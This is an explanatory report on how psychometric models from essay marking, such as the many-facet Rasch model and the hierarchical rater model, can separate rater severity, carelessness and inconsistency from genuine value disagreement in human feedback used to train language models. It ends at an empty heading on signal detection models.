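# Separating Rater Severity and Competence from Value Differences in Human Feedback

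## What can disagreement between human raters mean?

Developers of large language models pay people to score a model's answers, or to choose the better of two, and use the results to help train and test the model. These people, called raters, annotators or labellers in the literature, often disagree about the same answer. One rater may be stricter than the others, another may click through without reading, and another may avoid the ends of the scale. Raters may also read carefully and understand the task but hold different values about what makes an answer good. Developers have good reason to correct for strictness and remove careless ratings. It is harder to decide whether to correct for or remove differences in values, and developers can only make that decision if they can distinguish those differences from the other causes of disagreement.

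Examination boards have faced most of this problem for over a century, because essays need human markers. Educational statisticians have built models that estimate how strict or erratic each marker is, and researchers have begun to apply those models to human feedback on AI. But people rating AI can also disagree because their values differ, and essay marking can mostly disallow that kind of disagreement.

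### From ratings to a reward model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes ratings, where a person scores a single response (from 1 to 5, say), from rankings, where a person puts responses to the same prompt in order. Developers mostly train on rankings. A typical form shows two responses and a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers then discard much of that detail. Anthropic's early work, for example, collected preferences on an eight-point scale but kept only the winner for training. The winner may still be a poor response, since the rater only has to prefer it to the other one.

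These comparisons train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher numbers, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, give the usual link between the numbers and the choices, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model:

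P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) is the reward, or quality, of response A. It is a latent variable, which means researchers infer it from ratings and never observe it directly. Its unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds. If A and B have equal rewards, raters are equally likely to choose either. If A's reward is one logit higher, they choose A about 73% of the time, and if it is two logits higher, about 88%.

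The formula also illustrates a problem that recurs throughout this subject. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, so every probability stays the same. No number of comparisons could therefore show whether the rewards are centred around 0 or around 10. Statisticians say a parameter is identified when different values of it imply different data, so that enough data could tell the values apart. The overall level of reward is not identified, although differences in reward are. Fixing a lack of identification requires an extra assumption or a new kind of data, since more data of the same kind can't help. For reward levels the problem is harmless, because developers only need to know which response is better. It would matter much more if "this rater is careless" and "this rater has other values" fitted the data equally well.

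The formula has no term for the rater. A developer who pools comparisons from many people and fits a single r therefore assumes that they are all judging the same quality and sometimes make mistakes. Liu and colleagues state explicitly that this approach assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism, and they point out that real annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency.

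*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the assumption fails. When asked what year Malaysia became independent, one person may answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Neither person has made a mistake. In the study, 20 Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 prompts. Three people judged three responses to each prompt, and they could accept as many as they liked. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by two of the three judges. Chua and colleagues conclude that a method that keeps only one winner discards answers that people regard as valid.

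That may well be right, but the 79% is weak support for it. Participants accepted about 65% of all the responses they saw, and people accepting responses at random at that rate would produce the same pattern on roughly 80% of prompts. The written reasons participants gave are better evidence, because people clicking at random would not give coherent arguments for their choices.

### Essay marking and the authority of the rubric

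Complaints about examiners go back at least to 1890, when an article by Francis Edgeworth on competitive examinations used the phrase "element of chance", which Eckes (2017) quotes in *Rater effects*. Meadows and Billington trace the research on unreliable marking back to a 1912 study by Starch and Elliott. According to Chance's *The Grabovsky Curve*, scores on essay examinations in the early twentieth century commonly varied as much between raters of the same essay as between examinees answering the same question. Some ninety years later, the psychometrician Darrell Bock found the same thing in a Californian examination for teachers. The early researchers concluded that raters needed better training, which assumes that there is a standard to train them towards.

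Essay marking has a standard against which a marker can be wrong. A rubric sets out what earns each score, and Eckes treats it as the working definition of what the examination measures. Someone also has the power to enforce it. Baird, Hayes and colleagues (2013), in *Marker effects and examination reliability*, a report for the English examinations regulator Ofqual, describe how two school examinations, in geography and psychology, were marked. The chief examiner marked some answers in advance, and the marking system mixed these, unlabelled, into each marker's ordinary work. Supervisors also re-marked a sample of answers, and where they disagreed with the marker, their mark replaced the original. A marker who departed from the rubric because they thought it undervalued originality might have been right about education, but their mark would still have been an error.

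Some feedback on AI works the same way. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reprints the instructions that OpenAI gave to people scoring summaries of articles from 1 to 7. A summary that contained anything absent from the article could score at most 5 for accuracy, and raters who disagree about that can check the article. But for overall quality, the same instructions invited raters to count any other qualities they felt were important, and raters who disagree about those have no such reference to check. AI developers also often hire raters through crowdsourcing sites or for short projects, whereas large testing companies use highly trained markers, many of whom make a career of it.

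*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three roles that annotators can have, which bear on whose standard counts. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers don't have time to judge. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have some authority of their own to decide, as a representative sample of the public.

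What a dissenting rating means depends on the role the rater was given. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with themselves as a soft cut-off when they chose annotators. Disagreement with the researchers therefore counted as error. In a project from the same period, Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, so a crowdworker with an unusual view of harm was still following the instructions. Coyne adds that many instructions don't make the role clear. Annotators told to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" cannot know whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words, and some of their disagreement probably comes from answering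 different questions.

### Four raters

In an invented example, four people score six responses from 1 to 5. Responses O1 to O3 answer an ordinary prompt about removing a coffee stain. Responses C1 to C3 answer a contested prompt, in which a teenager asks for help keeping a relationship secret from strict parents. C1 gives practical help, C2 gives help with some cautions, and C3 urges the teenager to tell the parents.

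| Rater | O1 | O2 | O3 | C1 | C2 | C3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3.67 |
| Ben (severe) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.67 |
| Cal (careless) | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3.00 |
| Dee (dissenter) | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3.00 |

Ben shows severity, a tendency to score the same work lower than other raters do; the opposite is leniency. Eckes reports that researchers generally consider severity the most widespread and most damaging rater effect. Ben is also highly consistent. A rater is consistent when their scores scatter little around their own standard, and Ben always scores exactly one point below Ana. If the gap were zero on one response and two points on the next, Ben could be just as severe on average but much less consistent.

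Centrality means overusing the middle of the scale. A rater who shared Ana's opinions but avoided extreme scores might give 4, 3 and 3 to the first three responses, which would erase the difference between O2 and O3. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish warn that centrality can make AI systems of different quality look alike.

Both habits can come from miscalibration. A miscalibrated rater attends to the content and accepts the intended standard, but uses the scale differently than intended. Suppose the instructions give a 5 to any response without real faults, but Ben believes that nothing deserves a 5. He doesn't disagree with the developer about coffee stains or teenagers, and a short conversation might correct his scoring.

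A careless rater's scores do not depend on the content of the responses. They may look random, as Cal's do, or all be the same, as when a rater gives every response a 3.

Dee is a principled dissenter, someone whose ratings consistently follow a different standard and who would stand by that standard on reflection. Dee agrees with Ana about the stain and thinks a teenager should not deceive a parent.

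The conditions of stability and reflection exclude some people who might otherwise pass for dissenters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, or made up a preference on the spot from whatever came to mind. An attentive rater with no view on teenagers and secrets could produce scores much like Cal's. They also point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each would rate consistently by a different standard, but either might switch after hearing what the developer meant, which would show that their disagreement came from a misunderstanding. They list four signs of a genuine preference: it persists over time, survives a change of wording, predicts what the person chooses and fits with the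 person's related attitudes. A single round of ratings contains hardly any information about these signs.

Cal and Dee have the same mean, 3.0, and the same distribution of scores: one 1, two 2s, no 3s, two 4s and one 5. A quality check that looked only at raters' averages and the spread of their scores would have to keep both or reject both. Their correlations with Ana don't help either. The labels in the table are also stipulated. Dee's six scores are not enough to establish that Dee is a dissenter, because a rater who reversed the scale by mistake at the second prompt would have given the same scores.

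### Items, annotators or task wording

Disagreement can come from sources other than the raters. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) sort the causes of disagreement into the data (an ambiguous text), the task (vague instructions, a particular scale) and the annotators. They also separate systematic variation from random variation. As evidence of sizable random variation, they cite a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

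Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, investigated which source of disagreement dominates in feedback data. They used 720 items from Anthropic's published dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, each with a conversation and two candidate responses. Their 33 annotators, from a graduate computer science course, had an hour of training and were asked to judge "quality", which the instructions deliberately left undefined. Each item had two annotators, who both judged it twice, once by scoring each response from 1 to 5 and once, at a different time and in a new order, by choosing the better response and stating how much better it was.

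Overall, raters agreed about as much when they gave scores as when they gave preferences. Weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for preferences. This is evidence against the common belief that comparisons yield cleaner data.

But the items on which people disagreed changed between the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two annotators were three or four points apart, as they were for about 10% of the scores and 13% of the preferences. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was only 0.25, where 1 means identical sets, and the size of the disagreement on an item in one format correlated only weakly (0.2) with its size in the other. They conclude that very few items are ambiguous for everyone, and that disagreement depends largely on the task format and on who annotates.

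The first half of this conclusion is firmer than the second. Sets of those sizes would overlap by roughly 0.11 by chance alone, so items do contribute something. But with only two annotators per item, a single lapse of attention can make an item look ambiguous, which would by itself lower the overlap. The annotators' choices matched the preferences implied by their own earlier or later scores 60% of the time and contradicted them about 12% of the time (the remainder involved a "no preference"). Because no one repeated the task in the same format, we cannot tell how much of this inconsistency is due to the change of format and how much would have occurred anyway.

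The evidence on "who annotates" came from comparing people with language models, and the items that divided the people were almost entirely different from those that divided the models. *Whose Gold?* (2026) tests differences between groups of people more directly, by comparing two pools of annotators on the same items from MultiPref, a collection of preference judgments. Even on the 2,885 items where each pool was unanimous, the two pools disagreed with each other 9.2% of the time. Since unanimous items tend to be the easy ones, 9.2% is a lower bound on how often the pools differ. Occasional carelessness is a less natural explanation here, because everyone in a pool would have to make the same mistake, although the chance of that depends on how many people in each pool labeled each item. Both sets of labels produced the same ranking of AI models, so a developer who checked only the leaderboard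 would not have noticed that the pools differed.

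## How do examination researchers measure a rater's severity?

A rater's average score is a poor measure of severity because it also depends on the work the rater received. In a German language examination in 2001, two essay raters gave average scores of 3.45 and 3.48 on a scale from 2 to 5, but the second had weaker essays to mark. Using the many-facet Rasch model, Eckes estimated that the first was the third most severe of the eighteen raters and the second was the fifth most lenient (*Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, Council of Europe, 2009). John Michael Linacre set out the model in 1989, and it is still among the most widely used models of raters.

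### The terms of the model

In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed that a person's chance of answering a test question correctly depends only on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Linacre added the rater. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, write the model as a comparison between each score, k, and the score just below it:

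ln( P(k) / P(k − 1) ) = θ − β − α − τₖ

- θ is the quality of the work. It is a single number, the same for every rater.
- β is the difficulty of the item, which here means the task or the scoring criterion. A 5 for grammar may be harder to get than a 5 for overall impression.
- α is the severity of the rater.
- τₖ is the threshold for score k, the extra difficulty of reaching k rather than stopping at k − 1.

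Every term is in logits. Suppose that quality minus difficulty minus threshold is 1 for the step from 3 to 4. When choosing between a 3 and a 4, a rater with a severity of −1 then has log-odds of 2 of giving the 4, which is a probability of 0.88. The probability is 0.73 for a rater with a severity of 0 and 0.50 for a rater with a severity of 1.

Combining the steps gives the probability of each score on the scale. In Eckes's data, the three thresholds were −3.60, −0.10 and 3.70. If an essay's quality exceeds the difficulty of the criterion by 1 logit, the most severe rater on that panel (2.40) would give it a 3 about 72% of the time and a 4 about 20%. The most lenient rater (−2.24) would give it a 4 about 60% of the time and a 5 about 38%.

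Severity has no natural zero, so Eckes set zero at the panel's average, and "severe" there means more severe than that average. The word can also mislead on hate speech scales, where a higher score means more hateful content. Severe raters give lower scores, so a severe rater in Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), *Rating the Raters*, labels less content hateful.

### Comparing raters who scored different work

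Because the terms are added together, a rater's severity has the same effect on every piece of work. If Ben is one logit more severe than Ana on the essays they both marked, then in the model he is one logit more severe on everything. If Ben also shares some essays with a third rater, Fay, and is half a logit more lenient than her, then Fay must be one and a half logits more severe than Ana, even though Fay and Ana never marked the same essay.

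Linacre's software, Facets, does this for all the raters at once. It starts from provisional values, calculates the total score that each rater should have given and each examinee should have received, and adjusts the values until those totals match the real ones. Linacre explains in Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* that the totals contain all the information the model uses to estimate severity, so the pattern of scores behind a total makes no difference. Cal, the careless rater in the invented example, and Dee, the dissenter, each gave the same six responses a total of 18 points, so the model would assign them the same severity.

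Researchers can compare raters' severity even when the raters share little work. *Judging Plans and Facets* (Linacre, 1997) starts from a complete design, in which 12 judges each mark three essays from each of 32 examinees, and reduces the 1,152 ratings to 96. Each essay then gets only one rating, but each examinee's three essays go to three different judges. The reduced design links judges through the examinees they share, so it assumes that an examinee is equally able in all three essays. The estimates also become less precise.

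If two groups of raters share no work, their severities cannot be compared. Suppose raters 1 and 2 mark one batch of essays, and raters 3 and 4 mark another batch by different people. Adding 1 logit to both the severity of raters 1 and 2 and the quality of every essay in their batch changes no probability, just as adding 10 to every reward changes none. We therefore cannot tell from the data whether the first pair is stricter or had better essays to mark. A small data set in Winsteps' *Subset reconnection* has this form, and the software can only warn that there may be two disjoint subsets. Both pairs of raters in that data set used the same five criteria, but this doesn't make their severities comparable, because the pairs have no examinees in common.

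Large data sets can also be disconnected. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* analyses 142,030 marks from a clinical examination for physicians in the United Kingdom. The full set of marks formed one connected network, but those from sittings 8 and 9 alone split into 19 disjoint subsets.

To put raters on one scale, researchers usually have them all score some of the same work. In *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, a study of the Test of Spoken English, all raters scored six benchmark tapes as well as their normal load, and even smaller sets of those tapes were enough to link all the raters. Uto (2020) reports in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* that the accuracy of linking depends heavily on how many raters and tasks the data sets have in common, so a minimal link may still be inaccurate. If data collection is over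 and the raters have no shared work, the analyst has to rely on an assumption. For example, if batches were randomly assigned to raters, the analyst can treat them as equally good on average and attribute any remaining difference in scores to severity.

### An essay examination with eighteen raters

Eckes's data came from an early sitting of TestDaF, a test of German for foreign applicants to German universities. Eighteen trained specialists marked essays by 307 people for overall impression, treatment of the task, and language. Two raters marked each essay. The pairings split the raters into three groups that shared no essays, so one of the raters, Rater 06, also marked two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles.

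The raters' severities spanned 4.64 logits, about a third of the 14.93-logit range in the examinees' proficiency. On the original scale, the most severe rater would score an average essay 1.23 points lower than the most lenient rater would. Eckes then calculated the score each examinee would have received from a rater of average severity. Using these scores changed the final level of 53 of the 307 examinees (17.3%), lowering it for 41 and raising it for 12. One examinee, rated by the two most severe raters, moved up from the second-highest level to the highest.

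Those two raters were among the pairs that agreed most often, giving the same level to 12 of the 20 essays they shared. A quality check based only on agreement would have counted them among the most reliable pairs, even though their agreement mostly reflected shared harshness. Extensive training had not removed the differences in severity between raters. Eckes quotes McNamara, a researcher on language testing, who advises training raters to be consistent with themselves and using the model to compensate for stable differences between them.

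The comparisons between the three groups are less certain than these figures make them look. Rater 06 supplied only 102 of the 1,944 ratings. One group had just two members, and their position relative to everyone else depends on four essays. If Rater 06 was unusually harsh on those four, the model would treat the essays as poor and the two raters who scored them higher as lenient.

Raters seem to differ less in severity when the marking guide leaves less to their judgment. In *Rater-Mediated Listening Assessment*, Eckes (2020) had nine operational raters and one expert mark 200 examinees' answers to 15 short questions from the same test's listening section. All ten marked every answer, so linking was not a problem. They worked from a list of correct answers and marked each response right or wrong. They still differed significantly in severity, but by less than raters of writing or speaking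 usually do. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the skills and the raters also differed. But the result is consistent with the idea that some of the differences in severity among essay raters come from judgments the rubric does not settle.

### Raters who avoid the ends of the scale

The basic model assumes that all raters share one set of thresholds, so it cannot represent centrality, the tendency to avoid extreme scores. Linacre and colleagues also give a version in which each rater has their own thresholds. A rater who avoids extremes will give even weak work a 2 rather than a 1, and will give only very strong work a 5 rather than a 4, so that rater's thresholds lie far apart.

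Suppose most raters on a five-point scale have thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, while one central rater has thresholds of −3, −1, 1 and 3. Both sets average zero, so the central rater is no more severe than the others. For a response 2 logits above the item's difficulty, a typical rater of average severity gives a 5 about 57% of the time, while the central rater does so 21% of the time. The same percentages apply to giving a 1 to a response 2 logits below the difficulty.

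Linacre and colleagues tried both versions on an examination for laboratory technicians who prepare tissue samples, in which 15 judges rated 287 candidates from 0 to 3. The judges' severities spanned 0.86 logits with shared thresholds and 1.72 with personal thresholds. The ranking of candidates hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.998), so the examining board could use either version to decide who passed. The choice matters more for measuring how much the judges differed, since personal thresholds doubled the spread.

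*When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings*, a 2026 conference paper, similarly found that when raters are more severe in some score categories than in others, ignoring this biases the estimates of their overall severity. Estimating separate thresholds for each rater takes a lot of data. Linacre's rule of thumb is at least ten ratings in each category, but one of the 15 judges had given the lowest score only once in 160 ratings. Eckes and Jin (2021) use a model with a centrality parameter for each rater, which describes how much the rater favors or avoids the middle categories.

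### Ratings the model did not expect

Once the model has its estimates, it gives an expected score, e, for every rating, and a variance, w, which measures how far real scores should scatter around e. Researchers compare these with the actual score, x, and summarise the result for each rater in two ways:

outfit = average of (x − e)² / w

infit = sum of (x − e)² / sum of w

Infit and outfit are both about 1 when a rater's scores scatter as much as the model predicts, above 1 when they scatter more and below 1 when they scatter less. A single unexpected rating can raise outfit sharply. For example, a rater might have 19 unremarkable ratings, each with a variance of 0.7 and an average outfit contribution of 0.8. The twentieth response is so good that the model predicts a 5 with 90% probability and a 4 with 10%, but the rater gives it a 3. Outfit jumps to about 2.8 because the model predicted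 very little variance for that rating. Infit gives little weight to ratings with such small variances, so it only reaches about 1.1.

Linacre regards infit and outfit values between 0.5 and 1.5 as acceptable, while other researchers prefer limits of about 0.7 and 1.3. All the TestDaF raters were within Linacre's limits, but Rater 15, with an infit of 1.39 and an outfit of 1.43, was outside the narrower ones.

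Low values indicate that a rater's scores are too predictable. In Winsteps' *Rater misbehavior*, Linacre notes that this is usually true of raters with central tendencies and of those who play safe by guessing what their colleagues will say. A careless rater who gives every response a 3 also looks too predictable if the responses are all of middling quality, but if their quality varies widely, many of those 3s will be far from the expected ratings.

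Eckes mentions an idiosyncratic style, inconsistent rating and unusual work by the examinee as possible explanations for high infit values. The rater may be careless, may have misunderstood the scale, or may be applying another standard, and the statistic can't distinguish these cases. For example, lowering each of Ana's scores by two-thirds of a point, so that their average matches Cal's and Dee's, gives rough expected scores for both raters. The squared differences from these scores add up to 21.3 for each rater. With a variance of 0.7 per rating, both have an infit of 5.1. The expected scores also depend on who is on the panel. If most raters shared Dee's view of teenagers and secrets, Ana's ratings would misfit instead.

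Linacre suggests a more specific test for raters whose scores are unrelated to the work. The analyst refits the model on the false assumption that all the work is equally good, and looks for the raters who now fit best. This could expose a rater who clicks at random or always gives the same score. But it can't distinguish Cal from Dee, because when every piece of work has the same expected score, only the distribution of a rater's scores affects the fit, and theirs are the same.

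### Severity that varies with content

The individual differences do separate the two raters, even though their sum does not. Dee's scores for the three coffee-stain responses are each only two-thirds of a point above expectation, and the large surprises all concern the teenager. Cal's surprises occur on both prompts. To capture patterns of this sort, researchers add an interaction term, φ, for each combination of a rater and a type of content:

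ln( P(k) / P(k − 1) ) = θ − β − α − φ − τₖ

A positive φ means the rater is more severe on that content than usual, though Eckes's tables use the opposite sign. Each rater's interaction terms must average zero or satisfy some other constraint, because otherwise a rater's general severity could be shifted between α and φ. Researchers usually estimate the other terms first, hold them fixed, and then estimate φ from the remaining differences. They call this variation in severity across types of content differential rater functioning. The types of content can be criteria, topics, groups of examinees or sessions. Sachdeva and Boudol use interaction terms to look for survey questions on which language models rate differently from people.

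Eckes first searched the TestDaF data for interactions without testing a specific hypothesis. Of the 611 combinations of a rater and an examinee, 3.9% deviated by at least two standard errors, no more than expected by chance. Of the 54 combinations of a rater and a criterion, 18.5% deviated that much. So several raters were stricter about some criteria than about others, but they did not single out individual examinees. Eckes cites other work in which experienced raters fell into types, some giving more weight to vocabulary and syntax and others to fluency or correctness. Trained raters seem to keep their own views about what matters in an essay even when they share a rubric. Eckes also tested whether some raters treated men's and women's essays differently, and found no evidence that they did.

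Interaction terms for single pieces of work are much less reliable. One rater gave an examinee 12 points when the model predicted 9.1, so the rater was an estimated 3.57 logits more lenient than usual towards that person. The estimate came from three ratings and had a standard error of 1.16. When researchers test hundreds of combinations of rater and examinee, a few results like this will turn up by chance, so they need to adjust for the number of comparisons.

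An interaction term can also misrepresent a disagreement. With a separate severity for each prompt, the model would estimate that Dee is more severe about the teenager than about the coffee stain. But this only lowers Dee's infit from 5.1 to about 4.4, because Dee ranks the three responses about the teenager in nearly the opposite order to Ana. A severity term can raise or lower a rater's scores for a type of content, but it cannot reverse their order. Giving each rater a separate term for every response would remove Dee's misfit completely, but it would also remove Cal's, because there would then be as many terms as ratings.

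### Change the model or question the data?

Researchers disagree about what to do when ratings do not fit the model. In the Rasch tradition, the analyst keeps the model and investigates the data. Linacre writes in the Winsteps guide that statisticians tend to treat the data as the truth and look for a model to explain them, whereas Rasch analysts treat the latent variable (the quality the examination is meant to measure) as the truth. Ratings that don't fit may reveal something important, such as a mistake in the scoring key, but in Linacre's view they give a distorted picture of that quality. Sachdeva and Boudol also treat poor fit as information about the items, the raters or the construct being measured, and say the analyst should not adjust the model to get rid of it.

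The argument for this strictness is that it keeps comparisons simple. Suppose one rater's scores respond twice as strongly to quality as another's. That rater may be more generous towards good essays and harsher towards poor ones, in which case neither rater is more severe on all essays. When the Rasch model holds, the order of raters by severity is the same for all work, and an examinee's adjusted score does not depend on which raters marked it. A more flexible model does not guarantee this.

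The standard model assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that each rater is equally severe towards everyone they rate. In *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) consider both assumptions unrealistic in many settings. Their model lets raters differ in how sharply they distinguish good work from bad, in their thresholds, and in their severity towards each subject. If raters do differ in these ways, a model that ignores the differences can produce inaccurate estimates for both subjects and raters.

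But a model that accommodates unusual ratings also has to classify them. Mignemi and colleagues treat a rater's deviations on particular subjects as random draws around zero and interpret a large variance in those deviations as inconsistency. A rater who departs from the others on contested material for a stable reason would also have a large variance, and so would be interpreted as inconsistent. Under the stricter model, the same ratings would have appeared as misfit, and researchers would still have had to investigate the cause.

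## How do they tell a severe rater from an inconsistent one?

The standard Rasch model estimates each rater's severity but has no term for consistency. Researchers discover erratic raters only afterwards, from infit and outfit statistics, when those raters' scores have already influenced everyone else's estimates. Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, proposed a model that estimates severity and consistency together. It does this by adding a variable that the Rasch model lacks, for the score each piece of work should have received.

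### An ideal rating, a bias and a spread

The hierarchical rater model has two stages. In the first, an examinee produces a piece of work, which has an ideal rating, the score that an unbiased and perfectly consistent rater would give it under the rubric. Nobody observes this score. Its probability follows the Rasch formula without the term for the rater, so it depends on the examinee's ability and the difficulty of the task. In the second stage, each rater reports the ideal rating with some bias and some spread:

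P(score k) is proportional to exp( −(k − ξ − b)² / (2s²) )

- ξ is the ideal rating.
- b is the rater's bias, in points on the rating scale. A severe rater has a negative bias, so the sign is the opposite of the one for severity in the Rasch model.
- s is the rater's spread. A consistent rater has a small one.

The expression is a normal density, or bell curve, centred on the ideal rating plus the bias. Only whole scores are possible, so we get the probability of each score by dividing the curve's height at that score by the sum of its heights at all possible scores.

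Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 4, the ideal rating is 3 and the rater's bias is −1, which centres the curve on 2. With a spread of 0.5, the curve's heights at scores 0 to 4 are 0.0003, 0.135, 1, 0.135 and 0.0003. They add up to 1.27, so the rater gives a 2 with probability 1/1.27, or 79%. With a spread of 2, the heights are 0.61, 0.88, 1, 0.88 and 0.61, and the probability of a 2 is 25%.

| Rater, for work with an ideal rating of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
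|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias, spread 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 79% | 11% |
| Bias −1, spread 0.5 | 0% | 11% | 79% | 11% | 0% |
| Bias −1, spread 2 | 15% | 22% | 25% | 22% | 15% |

The last two raters both give this work a 2 on average, but one is consistently a point too harsh and the other could give it almost any score.

Averages can mislead even more at the ends of the scale, where a rater can only err in one direction. Scores from a rater with no bias and a spread of 2 would average about 2.8 for work that deserves a 4, and about 1.2 for work that deserves a 0. An erratic rater who scored mostly good work would therefore look severe. The model allows for this by predicting how much a given spread should pull scores towards the middle.

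Patz and colleagues estimate all the quantities together by simulation. The program starts with provisional values and draws an ideal rating for each response, using the raters' scores, their current biases and spreads, and the examinee's estimated ability. It then treats those ideal ratings as known and draws new biases and spreads. Repeating this thousands of times produces a range of plausible values for each quantity.

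### Many ratings of the same work

The main purpose of the ideal rating was to correct how the Rasch model counts evidence. If ten raters score one essay, the model treats their ratings as ten independent pieces of evidence about the writer's ability. But the writer may have been lucky with the topic, and then all ten ratings would reflect that luck.

Suppose a writer's essays vary around her true ability with a variance of 1, and each rater adds error with a variance of 1. If she writes five essays and three raters score each, the error in her average has a variance of 1/5 + 1/15, or 0.27. An analyst who treated the 15 ratings as independent would calculate 2/15, or 0.13. With 100 raters per essay, the correct variance is 0.20 because she has still written only five essays, but the mistaken calculation gives 0.004.

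The Rasch model's standard errors are therefore too small, and with enough raters the model would appear to measure ability perfectly, even if the examinee had done very few tasks. In the hierarchical model, extra raters only help to establish the ideal ratings, so the standard error can never fall below what it would be if those ratings were known. *The Hierarchical Rater Thresholds Model for Multiple Raters and Multiple Items* (Molenaar, Uluman and colleagues, 2021) also cites work showing that ignoring that raters scored the same response overstates an assessment's reliability.

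In *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective*, Linacre replied that the answer depends on whether raters act as independent experts, each with their own view of the true rating, or as scoring machines that should all produce the same one. Each additional expert provides new information about the examinee, much as an extra test question would, while additional machines provide none. The many-facet model suits raters who act as experts. Linacre accepts that real raters fall between the two, since examiners tell them both to use their expertise and to conform.

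He also objects to the bell curve because it treats the steps between scores as equal and ignores whatever part of the curve lies beyond the ends of the scale. Under the formula, when work deserves a 4, the top score, a rater with a bias of +1 and a spread of 2 would give it a 4 only 44% of the time. If everything above the top of the scale counted as a 4, the figure would be 77%. The model may therefore have to exaggerate a rater's leniency to explain why they give many 4s, and it can exaggerate severity in the same way at the bottom of the scale.

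### A simulation and a mathematics test

Patz and colleagues first simulated scores from three raters for 500 examinees on five items, giving the raters spreads of 0.06, 0.43 and 0.72. The hierarchical model's 95% intervals contained all the true values. The Rasch model's intervals contained only two of the five item difficulties. It placed the items too close together because erratic raters give middling scores to very good and very poor work, and the model treated those scores as accurate.

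The Rasch model's intervals for examinees were also too narrow. For the weakest examinee, whose true ability was −5.64, the Rasch interval ran from −4.11 to −1.97 and the hierarchical one from −6.46 to −2.28. Because the scores were simulated from the hierarchical model, this comparison shows what goes wrong when raters behave as that model assumes, but not whether real raters do.

The real data came from a trial of a fifth-grade mathematics exam in Florida. Thirty-eight raters scored 557 papers, each with 11 written-answer questions. Some raters scored whole papers, some scored a single question, and some scored a block of three or four questions. Every answer received six ratings, two under each of these arrangements.

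An analysis of three questions and seven raters shows how the model separates severity from inconsistency. Raters 12 and 16 were about equally severe, with biases of −0.27 and −0.25, but Rater 12's spread was 0.40 and Rater 16's was 0.72. According to the formula, a response that deserved a 2 would get a 2 from Rater 12 about 80% of the time and from Rater 16 only 52% of the time. Patz and colleagues suggest that such a result could justify looking for a cause, such as fatigue or a misunderstanding of the rubric.

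Rater 38, with a spread of 0.06, looked almost perfectly consistent. But they had scored only one of the three questions, and it was so hard that both raters gave a 0 to 230 of the 250 responses Rater 38 scored. Almost anyone would look consistent on those responses. The model gives each rater one spread for all their work, so it can't distinguish a careful rater from one whose work was easy to mark.

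When Patz and colleagues analysed all six ratings, the raters' biases ranged from −0.64 to 0.05 and their spreads from 0.06 to 0.70. Only Rater 19, who had scored just 70 responses, had a bias of more than half a point. With a bias that large, a rater's most likely score is no longer the ideal rating.

Oddly, 35 of the 38 biases were negative, which would mean that nearly everyone was harsher than the group. The many zeros may explain this. With a spread of 0.45 and no bias, a rater would give a 1 to about 8% of the responses that deserved a 0. A bias of −0.2 lowers this to 3%. If raters rarely disagreed about worthless answers, the model could fit that agreement best by assigning everyone a slightly negative bias. A small negative bias in these data is therefore weak evidence that a rater was harsh.

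The hierarchical model still fitted far better than the Rasch model. Patz and colleagues compared the two with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a model for each extra parameter. A difference of 10 counts as strong evidence, and the difference here was over 20,000. But the additional ratings did little to make the estimates of examinees' ability more precise. For one examinee, the 95% interval for ability was 2.20 logits wide with three questions and two ratings of each, and 1.26 with all 11 questions. With six ratings of each response it widened to 1.50, probably because the raters who scored whole papers disagreed with the others about that examinee's work.

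Inconsistency may do more harm than severity. Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018), in *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, analysed five years of scores from a large essay examination. They estimated that rater effects typically moved a grade by 2 points on a 50-point scale, and that 10% of essays would receive a score at least 5 points away from their actual quality. Most of this error came from inconsistency. An examination board can adjust for stable severity, but it can only reduce random error by collecting more ratings or giving erratic raters less weight.

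### Signal detection models

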